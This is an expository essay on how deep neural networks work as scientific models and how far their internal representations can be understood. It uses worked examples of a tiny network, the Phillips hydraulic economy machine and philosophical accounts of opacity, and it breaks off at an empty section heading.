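# Deep neural networks as models, and how far people can understand their internal representations

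## What a deep neural network is and what it would mean to understand one

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through many layers of simple units. People choose how to arrange the units, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. These networks write text and forecast the weather. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) lists scientific uses that include screening for anthrax spores, monitoring urban earthquakes and improving breast cancer diagnosis.

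In uses like these, the network is a model, and the part of the world it models is its target system. The makers of an ordinary scientific model can usually say what each part stands for because they put it there for a reason, but nobody chose the inner parts of a trained network in this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to read networks from within, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." People can still try to find out what a network has learned after it is trained, and judging how well they have done so takes some arithmetic and a few definitions.

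### A network small enough to work by hand

Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A weight is a number, learned in training, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit's activation is its value for a particular input. A very common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Søgaard compares it to a simple tax system in which nothing is due below a threshold and the bill rises in a straight line above it.

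Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output. Hidden unit A has weights 0.5 and −1. Hidden unit B has weights 1 and 1. The output multiplies A by 4 and B by 2 and adds the results. Now feed in 1 and 2. A's sum is 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.5, which ReLU cuts to 0. B's sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which stays. The output is 4 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6. Other inputs give other activations, while the six weights stay the same:

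| Inputs | A before the cut | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| 10, 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| 10, 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 10, 10 | −5 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Without the cut at zero, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum, four times the first input minus twice the second, and the inputs 1 and 2 would give 0. Because of the cut, the network follows that rule only where the first input is more than twice the second. For all other non-negative inputs, A stays at 0 and the output is twice the sum of the inputs.

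Every number in this network is visible, and a schoolchild could check them all, but nobody could tell from the numbers what any of them stands for. The inputs might be a patient's age and temperature, or the stock and price of a shop's umbrellas, and the sums would be the same. Even the labels are arbitrary, since swapping A and B along with their weights changes no output. Søgaard notes that a layer with ten interchangeable items already has more than 3.5 million equivalent orderings, which makes it hard to tell even whether two networks compute the same function.

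A real network repeats this step through many layers, and large language models have tens or hundreds of billions of weights. No one picks these weights by hand; they are learned through training. Suppose the right answer for the inputs 1 and 2 was 5. A loss function turns the error into a score. A common one, the squared loss, gives (6 − 5)² = 1. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. With a step size of 0.01, the output weight on B goes from 2 to 1.94, and B's own weights go from 1 and 1 to 0.96 and 0.92. The new output is about 5.43 and the squared loss about 0.19. A's weights don't change, because A's output was 0 for this input and a tiny change to its weights would have made no difference. Training repeats such steps over a great many examples.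 Researchers then test the network on data they kept out of training, and if it does badly they change the settings and start again, as Stein and Raidl (2026) describe in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*.

### Two senses of "representation"

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes two senses of "representation", a term used constantly in the study of neural networks. In the functional sense, which AI research shares with neuroscience, a representation is a pattern of activation that has an identifiable effect on what the system does. In the relational sense, the one that matters in the philosophy of scientific models, a representation stands for a target. Features of the model resemble, correspond to or denote features of the target, so people can reason about the target by studying the model.

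As Duede recognizes, networks trivially contain representations in the functional sense. For the inputs 1 and 2, the small network's hidden layer holds the pattern (0, 3), and the output depends on it. It is harder to establish that networks contain representations in the relational sense. Whoever assembled the data decided what the numbers at the two ends of a network stand for, such as a height in centimetres or a weight in kilograms, but nobody decided what the values in between stand for. Duede observes that nearly every variable in an ordinary linear regression can be interpreted in terms of the target. A hidden unit isn't guaranteed to have such an interpretation, and researchers who want one have to look for it.

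Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from psychiatry. In the older approach, a psychiatrist helps choose measures from brain images, such as cortical thickness, and a program uses them to make predictions. A deep network can instead compute its own intermediate quantities from the pixels. These may predict well, but it is hard to tell how the network arrived at them or whether they reflect anything psychiatrists would recognise.

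An internal representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that later layers use. Such a pattern need not stand for any part of the target in a way that a scientist could reason with. Much confusion in this field comes from assuming that it does, and Duede blames some of it on the vocabulary, which makes networks look more richly representational than anyone has shown them to be.

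### Opacity, transparency and intelligibility

Anyone who has a deep network's file can print out every weight, so it is a little odd to call the network a black box. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that deep networks are fully transparent in a plain mathematical sense. People lack another kind of knowledge about them, and philosophers studying computer simulations had defined this lack before deep learning became common. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of those elements.

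Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time, so something that is opaque to a person now can stop being opaque to them later. It also depends on what counts as "epistemically relevant". Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a certain step for the justification and another finds it too trivial to count. A language model is essentially opaque to every human being if all of its weights are relevant, but whether it is opaque remains an open question if a much smaller set of facts is enough. Ratti reports that Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity" in deep networks, meaning in part that the computer, not a person, constructs the details of the internal representations.

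Some philosophers go further. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* holds that we cannot know which algorithm a network implements, because the algorithm develops during training without anyone writing it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the relevant factors in a trained network as fundamentally unsurveyable. But the fact that no one wrote the algorithm seems to show only that no one knew it at the outset, not that no one can recover it later. Barez and colleagues cite work on recovering such algorithms, for instance on how toy networks do modular arithmetic.

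Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides the missing knowledge into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. In practice, someone can have one kind without another. Cosmologists ran the same model through two standard software packages and found coding errors that nobody had noticed, which was a failure of structural transparency. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the data, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal it.

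Creel says that someone with the inputs and weights of a smaller network could trace every unit's response to a new image and so predict the classification. In that sense, they would know how the code works. But they would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed, so the network would lack functional transparency. Duede thinks deep networks lack structural transparency as well. The two seem to disagree about how much "knowing how the code realises the algorithm" should include, since neither doubts that the calculations can be followed.

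Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offered two tests that practitioners find easier to apply. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The network with units A and B easily passes the first test and fails the second. Simulatability depends on a model's size, not its type, so Lipton concluded that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules or a linear model with a huge number of terms. He also warned that intuitive explanations of parameters can mislead. In a linear model, for example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. *Interpretable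 ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these tests, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Creel objects that being able to step through a calculation doesn't show that a person understands the program. For example, an input that immediately produces an error message is easy to trace, but tracing it reveals nothing about the rest of the program. Understanding the whole program requires knowing how its parts relate, which no number of individual traces can provide.

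Intelligibility comes closer to that. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), the philosophers de Regt and Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without exact calculation. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) later applied this criterion to research done with AI. It also applies to a model, or to someone's account of a network. Anyone who understands where unit A switches off can predict, without multiplying anything, that the output will fall and then rise if the first input stays at 10 and the second increases from 0. The table confirms this (40, 30, 40), but a person who had only worked through its rows one by one might not have predicted it.

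Intelligibility depends on the skills of the people concerned, and it does not guarantee truth. De Regt later set out his theory in a book. A review of it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, raises the worry that a just-so story could be intelligible, consistent and in line with the observations, and still explain nothing. The same worry applies to neural networks, because a neat account of what a unit does is easy to use and believe but may be wrong.

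### The trained network and its training

All of this concerns the finished network, but the training that produced it can be opaque too, and writers do not always say which they mean. Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts cannot say, upon inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data. Stein and Raidl similarly distinguish prediction opacity from learning opacity, though their learning opacity includes everything puzzling about how the weights change over time.

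*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* calls the training procedure transparent and points out that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. Stein and Raidl say that even a network's designers, with full access to the process, may not understand how it learns. Both can be right, because knowing the rule for updating a weight is different from knowing what that rule does over a long run, with an enormous number of weights affecting each other. Stein and Raidl attribute this difficulty to the random starting weights, feedback in the updating and sensitivity to the data. They think some of it may be irreducible, since removing these properties would change how networks learn. According to Søgaard, two networks that start from different random weights will be influenced by different examples even if they see the same data in the same order.

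Søgaard also tries to find the source of each kind of opacity by taking a model that everyone agrees is transparent, such as a small decision tree, adding one property of deep networks, and checking whether it becomes opaque. Continuous values and nonlinear functions do not make it opaque. Size makes inference opaque, because nobody can keep track of millions of nested conditions, but it does not make training opaque, since even in an enormous model of a simple statistical kind each parameter may be a number that anyone could compute from the data. The test is persuasive on whether people can understand why an output follows from an input, but it does not address what hidden units mean. The network with units A and B is tiny, and its hidden units still have no meaning that a reader could look up.

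### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

Researchers who look for such meanings speak of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. In the small network, the activations of A and B place each input at a point on a plane, and a feature might run along one axis or diagonally between the two axes. A network can also represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. Barez and colleagues mention an early study of image networks in which the first layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Unit A and the weights into and out of it form a very small circuit, which adds an extra amount whenever the first input is more than twice the second.

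A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. Barez and colleagues report that probing studies found many such properties between 2016 and 2019, but that researchers must still be careful about what they conclude from these findings. An intervention changes an activation or a weight to test whether the output changes as an explanation predicts.

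The small network shows why both are necessary. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, C, with input weights 1 and 0 and an output weight of 0. Whenever the first input is positive, C equals it, so a probe on C would recover that input perfectly. But forcing C to 100 does not change the output, because the network does not use the information in C. Forcing B to 0 on the inputs 1 and 2, however, lowers the output from 6 to 0. A probe can therefore show that a unit holds information, but it takes an intervention to test whether the network uses it. Interventions can also mislead if they are tried on too few inputs. Forcing A to 0 on the inputs 1 and 2 changes nothing, because A is already 0, and a researcher who tried no other inputs might conclude that A does not matter. On the inputs 4 and 1, the same change lowers the output from 14 to 10.

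With real networks, then, there are four things to find out about any claim to understand one:

1. Can people say what an element stands for? For A and B they cannot, however long they stare at the weights.
2. Can they say how the elements work together? For A and B they can, completely.
3. Can they foresee behaviour without running the network? This is the intelligibility criterion applied to the network, and it is a sterner demand than following a calculation after the fact.
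4. Can they connect the elements to the target system? A clear label does not settle this. Lipton recalls a model of pneumonia patients that gave a lower risk of death to those who also had asthma. Anyone could read the word "asthma", and the association in the records was real, but it came from the more aggressive treatment that those patients had received.

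## How analogue models and computer models work

The parts of a model are easier to connect to the world when somebody designed them to correspond to it. In *Models and Metaphors* (1962), the philosopher Max Black called models of this kind analogue models. An analogue model is a material object, system or process that reproduces, in a new medium, "the structure or web of relationships in the original." One of Black's examples was a hydraulic model of an economy.

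### Matching parts and preserving relations

Black requires a point-by-point correspondence, or isomorphism, between the model and its target. Each relevant element of the model must pair with exactly one element of the target, and vice versa. The pairing must also preserve relations, so if one tank feeds another in the model, whatever the first tank stands for must feed whatever the second stands for.

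The modeller decides which elements are relevant, so the pairing is partly a convention, and users need rules of interpretation to get from a reading on the model to a claim about the target. These rules can be far from obvious. Sterrett's *Experimentation on Analogue Models* describes a laboratory model of Lake Superior that was 300,000 times smaller than the lake horizontally but only 1,000 times smaller vertically. A day on the lake corresponded to 9.1 seconds in the laboratory. The conversion follows from the physics of long waves, whose speed is proportional to the square root of the depth. Making the water 1,000 times shallower slows the waves by a factor of about 32, but they have 300,000 times less distance to cover, so everything happens roughly 9,500 times faster, rather than 300,000 times faster.

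The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished positive, negative and neutral analogies between a model and its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains them with the model of a gas as a collection of billiard balls. Balls and molecules both have mass, which is part of the positive analogy, but only the balls are coloured, which is part of the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers what is not yet known, such as whether balls and molecules have the same cross-section when they scatter. Neutral analogies make a model useful in research because they suggest what to check next.

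Black held that analogue models yield plausible hypotheses, not proofs, and that any match they suggest needs independent confirmation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Bartha sets a stricter limit. Scientists already know the facts about the analogy, so observing them cannot make a hypothesis about the target more probable. They can only justify taking the hypothesis seriously. Hesse, by contrast, thought an analogy could confirm a hypothesis if the two systems were alike in their concrete features and did not merely share an equation. *The Material Theory of Induction* expresses doubt that any formal scheme, including Hesse's and Bartha's, can separate good analogies from bad ones without some intuitive judgement.

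Sterrett is more confident about analogue models, since researchers who use them have to justify the mapping, usually with a principle or an equation. That seems right for the tank model of Lake Superior, because the same well-tested physics applies to the tank and the lake. There is no comparable physics for an economy, so Black's warning applies more strongly to a water model of one.

### Phillips's hydraulic machine

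Bill Phillips, a New Zealand engineer who had become a student at the London School of Economics, built such a model in a garage in 1949 with the economist Walter Newlyn. Bissell (2007), in *The Moniac*, reproduces the sketch and the equations that Phillips started from. They concern a single tank. Production flows in, consumption flows out, and the level shows the stock of unsold goods. Let u be production, v consumption, w the stock and p the price, all measured from a point where the system is in balance. Then:

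- u − v = dw/dt (the stock changes by the difference between the two flows)
- u = ap, v = bp and w = cp (production, consumption and stock each vary in proportion to the price)

The equation in the first line is true by definition, and those in the second are hypotheses about people. If consumption suddenly rises by Δv, the price follows the curve

p = Δv/(a − b) × (1 − e^((a − b)t/c)).

Suppose a is 1, b is −1, c is −2 and consumption jumps by 4. The price then rises by 1.26 after one unit of time and 1.73 after two, and levels off at 2. By then production is up by 2, the higher price has cut the extra consumption from 4 to 2, and the stock has fallen by 4. The level in the tank drops quickly at first, then more slowly until it stops.

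The full machine joins several tanks into a circuit about as tall as a person. *The Phillips Machine and 3D Models in Economics* (de Vries, 2024) traces the route through the larger 1950 version. The table follows that route and adds Bissell's account of the controls.

| Part of the machine | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Coloured water | Money |
| Bottom tank | Money needed to carry on the current level of activity |
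| Water pumped from the bottom tank to the top | National income |
| Branch to the government side, and the flow back | Taxation; government spending |
| Branch to the financial side, and the flow back | Saving; investment |
| What remains in the central stream after tax and saving | Consumption |
| Branch to the international side, and the flow back | Imports; exports |
| "Surplus balances" tank | Money beyond what current activity needs |
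| Valves moved by floats and pulleys | The ways in which one quantity regulates another |
| Shape of an adjustable cam | The curve that links two quantities |

A simplified machine with no foreign trade can show the effect of a tax rise, using invented numbers. Before the rise, 100 units of water pass the top each minute as national income. The government takes 20% in tax, and households save a quarter of the remaining 80 units and spend the other 60. Government spending and investment each return 20 units to the stream. The bottom tank's level stays steady because it receives 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 units a minute, the same amount it sends out.

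If the tax is set at 25% and government spending and investment stay the same, households have 75 left and spend 56.25. Only 96.25 then reaches the bottom tank while 100 is still leaving it, so the level falls. Because the outflow depends on the level, national income falls too, which cuts consumption again. The water settles when the inflow equals the outflow. If Y is national income, that happens when Y = 0.75 × 0.75 × Y + 40, so Y is about 91.4.

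The table translates this result into the claim that if the government raises taxes and does not spend the proceeds, national income falls by about 8.6. That is more than twice the 3.75 by which households first cut their spending. Tax revenue rises from 20 to about 22.9, rather than to the 25 it would reach if income stayed the same. Whether a real country would behave like this depends on whether its people keep saving a quarter of their after-tax income and whether investment stays constant. On the actual machine, investment might change, because floats and pulleys linked some of the flows that this example holds fixed.

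Bissell reports a claimed accuracy of ±4%, so nobody valued the machine mainly for its arithmetic, but it was good for teaching. It simulated several years of economic change in a few minutes, and students could see whether a level was rising or falling without solving an equation. This is very close to what de Regt and Dieks mean by intelligibility. *Fluid Assets* (Wiles, 2012) describes a favourite demonstration in which one student ran the Bank of England and another ran the Treasury. Both aimed for the same national income but could not coordinate, and the result was always a calamity.

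### Machines that share a mechanism with their targets

Using water to represent money did not imply that money was physically like water. Some builders of the same period made a bolder claim, that their machines worked on the same principle as the things they modelled. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Feedback means that a system's output affects its own later input.

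*Working Models and the Synthetic Method* (Asaro, 2006) examines two of these machines, both from 1948. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built one of them, the homeostat, from four connected units, each with a needle in a trough of water. When a needle strayed from the centre, a charge built up and eventually switched the unit to a new electrical resistance from a set of random values. The units went on switching until all four needles settled in the centre. If someone pushed a needle aside or reversed a connection, the switching could start again. Ashby offered the homeostat as a model of how an organism keeps conditions such as temperature and blood pressure within bounds, and of how it might learn to do so by trial and error.

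The brain physiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Each had two motors and two sensors. A bump on the shell reversed the drive, and a bright light stopped the steering motor, so the tortoise drove straight towards the light. The robots avoided obstacles and returned to their hutch when their batteries ran low. One of them also reacted to its own lamp in a mirror, which Walter called self-recognition.

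These machines refuted the view that only living tissue could behave in such ways. Asaro calls that a fairly weak form of argument, though an important one at the time. It shows that a mechanism is sufficient for a kind of behaviour, but an animal might produce the same behaviour by other means. "Self-recognition" is also too strong a term for what two sensors and two motors can do, since nothing in the wiring corresponds to a self. Even so, the builders had said which parts mattered, so a biologist who doubted the claim could check whether animals had anything similar.

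### One machine that can imitate the others

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a very different kind of machine, an imaginary one based on the clerks, known as computers, who did long calculations by following exact instructions with pencil and paper. The machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A finite table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The table is itself a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape too. A universal machine takes another machine's table as part of its input and carries out the rules one at a time. It can compute anything the other machine can, if it has enough time and tape.

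A very small table shows how this works.

| State now | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 0 | B | 0 |
| 1 | A | 1 |
| 1 | B | 0 |

If 0 means locked, 1 means unlocked, A is someone inserting a coin and B is someone pushing through, the table describes a turnstile. A computer can imitate the turnstile by storing the four rows and the current state, looking up the row for each new event and replacing the old state with the next one. The same computer needs only a different table to imitate a chess clock or a lift. Turing said in 1946 that a digital computer could in theory serve "as a model of any other machine" if it stored the right instructions.

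A computer program can also simulate the Phillips machine. It can store the level of each tank as a number and, for each small step of time, add the inflow and subtract the outflow. This only approximates a smooth flow, but shorter steps make the approximation closer. The computer needs a finite set of exact instructions for calculating or approximating the target's behaviour, but none of its parts has to resemble a part of the target.

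### What the program leaves open

Like the sums in the small neural network, these rules fit more than one target. The four rows describe a turnstile, but they also describe a lamp with separate on and off buttons if 0 means dark, 1 means lit, and A and B are the buttons.

Even when researchers agree on the target, they must choose which level of the program should match it. Suppose a psychologist writes a program that multiplies 6 by 7, as a model of a child doing sums. She may claim only that the program matches the child in mathematical form, giving the same answers. She may claim that the child uses the same algorithm as the program, adding 6 seven times, in which case the child should take longer over 6 × 9 than over 6 × 2. She may think that the child, like the program, works by manipulating symbols for numbers, whatever the exact steps. Early AI researchers often held a similar view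 about thought in general. Or she may care about the hardware, like the researchers who asked whether computers that do many things in parallel model the brain better than computers that do one thing at a time. The same program is compatible with all these claims, so she has to say which one she is making.

Monte Carlo simulation clearly shows the gap between a computer model's method and the mechanism of its target, because the same method serves so many purposes. It repeatedly draws random inputs, calculates a result for each and combines the results into an estimate. For example, to estimate the area of a lake on a map covering one square kilometre, one can pick 10,000 points at random. If 3,100 of them land in the water, the lake covers about 0.31 square kilometres. The first computer simulations to use the method modelled the ignition of a nuclear bomb, and statisticians and designers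 of evolutionary programs later adopted it. Its success in all these cases doesn't imply that a bomb, a lake and an evolving population share a mechanism. Nor does the use of random draws show that the target behaves randomly. In a simulation of particles, a draw may represent a chance collision, but the points used to measure the lake don't represent any random process in it.

This problem is different from complexity. A programmer could reduce the lake simulation to a few well-commented lines, and a reader who understood each line would know exactly how the program produces its estimate. The reader would still have to learn from another source that the random draws don't represent anything in the lake.

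Making an algorithm easier to follow helps when the algorithm itself is meant to match the process being modelled. If a psychologist claims that children multiply by repeated addition, a clearer program makes her claim easier to understand and test. In other cases, people can learn what parts of a model represent even if the model remains complex. A weather simulation may have too many steps for anyone to follow, but if its makers have recorded that a certain number is the air temperature over Paris, a forecaster knows what that number represents.

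### Where the contrast weakens

Someone has to choose what a model should match, whether it is an analogue model or a computer model, so even an analogue model's meaning does not come from its parts alone. Ashby, who built one of the best-known analogue models, listed four possible models of a cat's brain: an anatomical copy in wax, a jelly that vibrates as the brain does when struck, a biochemical soup that reacts to drugs as the brain does, and a computer programmed to respond to sounds as the brain would. He thought that each could be justified in its own context and that none had absolute authority.

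Analogue hardware can also give almost as little indication as a program of what it represents. A swinging pendulum and an oscillating electrical circuit satisfy the same equation, and Sterrett notes that engineers used circuits to model anything that obeyed certain classes of differential equations. Someone who found one of these circuits could not tell whether it had represented a bridge or a car's suspension.

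The water in Phillips's machine behaved like money because the plastic slots it flowed through were cut to the right shape. Phillips wanted the outflow from a tank to be proportional to the depth of the water, but outflow through a slot of even width grows faster than that. According to Bissell, the machine's slots therefore taper, with a width inversely proportional to the square root of the height.

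Some economic relations were hard to represent with water. De Vries points out that water cannot defy gravity, even where the economics might require it. Wiles reports that the machine could not handle the general price level, which bothered Phillips. He tried drilling a hole in one of the tubes so that water squirted out whenever there was inflation, and his colleagues regularly came back to find the room flooded. Wiles also says that the machine was fixed to the British economy of 1949 and that different conditions would have required a new machine. That is probably too strong, since the cams were adjustable, but a user would still have needed to know which curves to change.

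An analogy can also be convincing but wrong. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults judge an analogy to be sounder when its two sides share a systematic structure of relations. The Phillips machine had a lot of structure, and it would have kept much of it even if all its curves had been wrong.

The parts of a computer model can be labelled as clearly as the tanks in the Phillips machine. Ryder and Cavana (2021), in *A System Dynamics Translation of the Phillips Machine*, recast the machine in system dynamics, a style of computer modelling built from stocks, flows and feedback. Modellers who work in this style name each stock and flow after something in the target, and a reader can dispute any of them. It matters most that somebody has decided what each part stands for and written it down, which can be done for software as well as for a physical model.

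The water model still has an advantage over a program because water does not vanish. Inflow minus outflow equals the change in a tank's level, and a mistake in the plumbing causes a visible spill. A program follows that rule only if someone writes it in, and an error that loses a little money at every step may still produce a plausible graph.

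## Where deep neural networks stand among scientific models

A trained deep network is a computer model whose inner parts nobody has labelled. In 2022 the philosopher Hajo Greif argued that this is less unusual than it seems, because every computer model leaves open which of its parts should match the world. He thought deep networks differ from other computer models because their makers are not trying to explain anything. Other philosophers have since debated whether such networks represent the world at all.

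### A difficulty that all computer models share

Greif considers a model transparent to the degree that its users can grasp the elements that matter for their purpose, either by perceiving them or by having concepts for them. The same model can therefore be clear at one level and obscure at another. Many researchers instead treat opacity as a fault in the algorithm, which engineers can repair by making the algorithm simpler or easier to follow.

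He then distinguishes two difficulties that people often confuse. A calculation may be too long or tangled for anyone to follow, or the problem may have no analytic solution, meaning no formula that gives the answer directly. A bank balance that grows by 5% a year has such a formula. After 40 years it is the starting sum times 1.05 to the power of 40 (about 7.04), so nobody has to work out the years in between. The motion of three stars pulling on each other generally has no such formula, so a computer must calculate it in small steps. A tidier program would make those steps easier to read but would not provide a formula.

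Astronomers still understand their simulation quite well, because they know which numbers are masses and which are positions, and they can compare the results with the sky. So understanding a model doesn't always require following every calculation. Greif adds that following every calculation isn't sufficient either, because the algorithm doesn't determine which level of the program should match the target. Greif concludes that all computer models have this problem, though the size and strangeness of deep networks make it worse.

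Greif does find one difference, in their purpose. Many of the neural networks of the 1980s were attempts to model how the brain processes information. Deep networks kept the basic design, but their builders changed it to improve performance. They added more layers than any known brain has, limited which units connect to which, mixed different kinds of unit and found ways to stop the network from fitting quirks of its training data. Greif calls deep networks essentially indifferent to scientific explanation, and says that scientists cannot use them for it as they use analogue models or more traditional computer models.

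### Three strategies and the example of predictive processing

Greif extends de Regt's demand for intelligibility from theories to models, and sees three strategies for dealing with it. Suppose a water authority has a deep network that forecasts floods from rain and temperature records.

- The authority can drop the demand. It wants good forecasts, and it keeps the network for as long as the forecasts are good.
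- It can build a simpler model of the network's calculations, which might show that rain over the previous three days has the most influence on the forecast. Greif puts explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems easier to follow, under this heading.
- It can use a model whose parts a hydrologist can reason with. If one part stands for frozen ground, she can expect a worse flood when rain falls on it, before anyone runs the model.

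Greif thinks that using deep networks usually goes with dropping the demand. He objects that explainable AI concerns the inside of the network. If the authority learns that three days of rain dominate the forecast, it has learned something about the forecast, but someone still has to check separately whether the river depends on rain in the same way.

Greif's example of the hydrologist's strategy is predictive processing, a theory of how the brain works. According to this theory, the brain uses a model of its surroundings to predict what the senses will deliver. Predictions travel down through a hierarchy, and mainly the errors travel up. Engineers can compress images in a similar way, storing a row of pixels with brightness 7, 7, 7, 7, 9, 9 as 7, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, where each number after the first is the change from the previous pixel. If the brain expects a brightness of 10 and receives 13,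 the error is 3, and revising the expectation to 12 cuts it to 1. An animal can also reduce the error by acting so that its senses deliver what it expected.

Computer models of predictive processing are neural networks too. But their makers claim that the brain carries out much the same algorithm, so neuroscientists know to look for a match at the level of the algorithm. People who understand the algorithm can also foresee some of its consequences without calculating, such as a weaker response to a sound that the brain has learned to expect.

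This makes the models intelligible but not necessarily true, and Greif acknowledged that nobody had independently verified them. The most ambitious version of the theory, the free energy principle, applies the same idea to all living systems, which makes it hard to test on any one brain. A matching algorithm also doesn't reveal what individual units represent. A predictive processing network learns its model of the world from its input, much as a deep network does, so researchers might know that a unit carries an error without knowing what the error is about.

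### Is the indifference in the networks or in their users?

Most of Greif's evidence is about how models are used. He says that transparency depends mainly on the purposes of modelling, not on computational properties. He notes that predictive processing and deep learning rest on similar principles and have drawn on the same researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. He also accepts that a deep network can partly model human vision if its builders restrict its layers and operations to what is biologically plausible, though he thinks this makes it more like the older networks.

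All this is hard to reconcile with calling the indifference "essential". Suppose a company trains a network to sort photographs, and a neuroscientist later claims that the network's layers correspond to stages of vision in monkeys. Experiments can now support or refute a claim about a particular level of the network, though no weight has changed, so the indifference was the company's and not a property of the network.

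Still, a network's opacity limits what people can do with it. Ratti gives an example from cancer genomics, where opacity hinders explanation but has little effect on classification. To explain how a cancer works with a trained model, biologists would have to match the model's components with biological entities and processes, and the relations among those components with relations among those entities. Models with more features tend to predict better, but their size makes both tasks harder, and Ratti considers them impossible in this case. The same models can still sort tumours into molecular types, which biologists can check against clinical and laboratory measures.

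Ratti adds that the tools influence scientists' goals, because those who adopt them come under pressure to put prediction and classification ahead of mechanism. A weaker version of Greif's conclusion still holds, which is that deep networks are hard to build explanatory models from, and the people who choose them have usually wanted something other than explanation.

### Boge's case that networks lack content

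Florian Boge argued in 2022 that the mapping from inputs to outputs that a deep neural network learns from data is an instrumental model, because it can predict well even though most of its elements do not represent anything. A physicist who uses a network to look for new particles is using this mapping as the model. The network could also be treated as a crude model of a brain or an abstract model of human learning, but the physicist has neither in mind.

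Compare an equation for something that swings back and forth and gradually stops:

acceleration = −2γ × velocity − ω² × position

In the equation for a mass on a spring, γ measures friction and ω measures how fast the mass would oscillate without friction. If a scientist uses the same equation for the concentration of a chemical, "position" becomes the distance from a baseline concentration, and the other symbols also take on new meanings. If the inputs of the small network with units A and B change from a patient's age and temperature to the stock and price of umbrellas, the output takes on a new meaning, but the weight of −1 into unit A doesn't represent anything in either case.

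Boge distinguishes this lack of content from a lack of realism. In the 1970s Thomas Schelling modelled racial segregation with pieces of two colours on a board. A piece moves if too few of its neighbours share its colour, and even mild preferences produce a segregated board. The model is unrealistic, but each piece stands for a resident and each move for a change of home, so it suggests a mechanism for segregation. A deep network might fit data from a real city much more closely without suggesting a mechanism.

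A referee of Boge's paper objected that units in image networks respond to recognisable things such as edges, so a network might have developed its own internal model of the patterns in its data. Boge replied that models are tools of conscious users, so this internal model does not exist until a scientist constructs it. His reply depends partly on how he chooses to use the word "model". He also concedes a good deal by implying that a scientist could construct one. Boge shows that networks can predict without content, but not that they can never acquire any.

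His distinction between two dimensions of opacity holds up better. He uses "h-opacity" for not knowing how a network learns and "w-opacity" for not knowing what it has learned from the data. W-opacity matters in particle physics, where researchers usually compute informative quantities, such as the mass of a decayed particle, from simpler measurements. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson reported in 2014 that a deep network did well with only the simpler measurements and improved only modestly when they added the computed quantities, which other methods depended on much more. The network had apparently extracted something equivalent from the simpler measurements, but its performance alone did not show what that was.

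Boge argues that the two dimensions are independent because researchers can investigate each without the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information the hidden layers of networks held about the inputs and the correct outputs during training. The layers first gained information about the outputs, then lost information about the inputs. Later work found that this result depends heavily on which function each unit applies to its summed inputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's data were dots on a sphere that could have stood for almost anything, so their study was about how networks learn rather than about any particular subject.

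Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek tested which physical quantities a network used to pick out simulated traces of a hypothetical particle. They reweighted the data so that a chosen quantity no longer carried information, then looked for a drop in performance. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer pick out the traces once they removed the information about mass. For another, it kept some ability until they also removed the information about a quantity related to the angles at which particles emerge. They could therefore identify what the network relied on without knowing how it had learned to do so.

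However, these physicists knew which quantities to remove because they understood the physics behind their simulated data. In a search for something new, a network may rely on a quantity that nobody has a concept for, and so nobody can define it or remove it. Boge thinks ordinary simulations don't have this problem, since people first decide what the simulation is about.

### Sullivan's comparison with toy models

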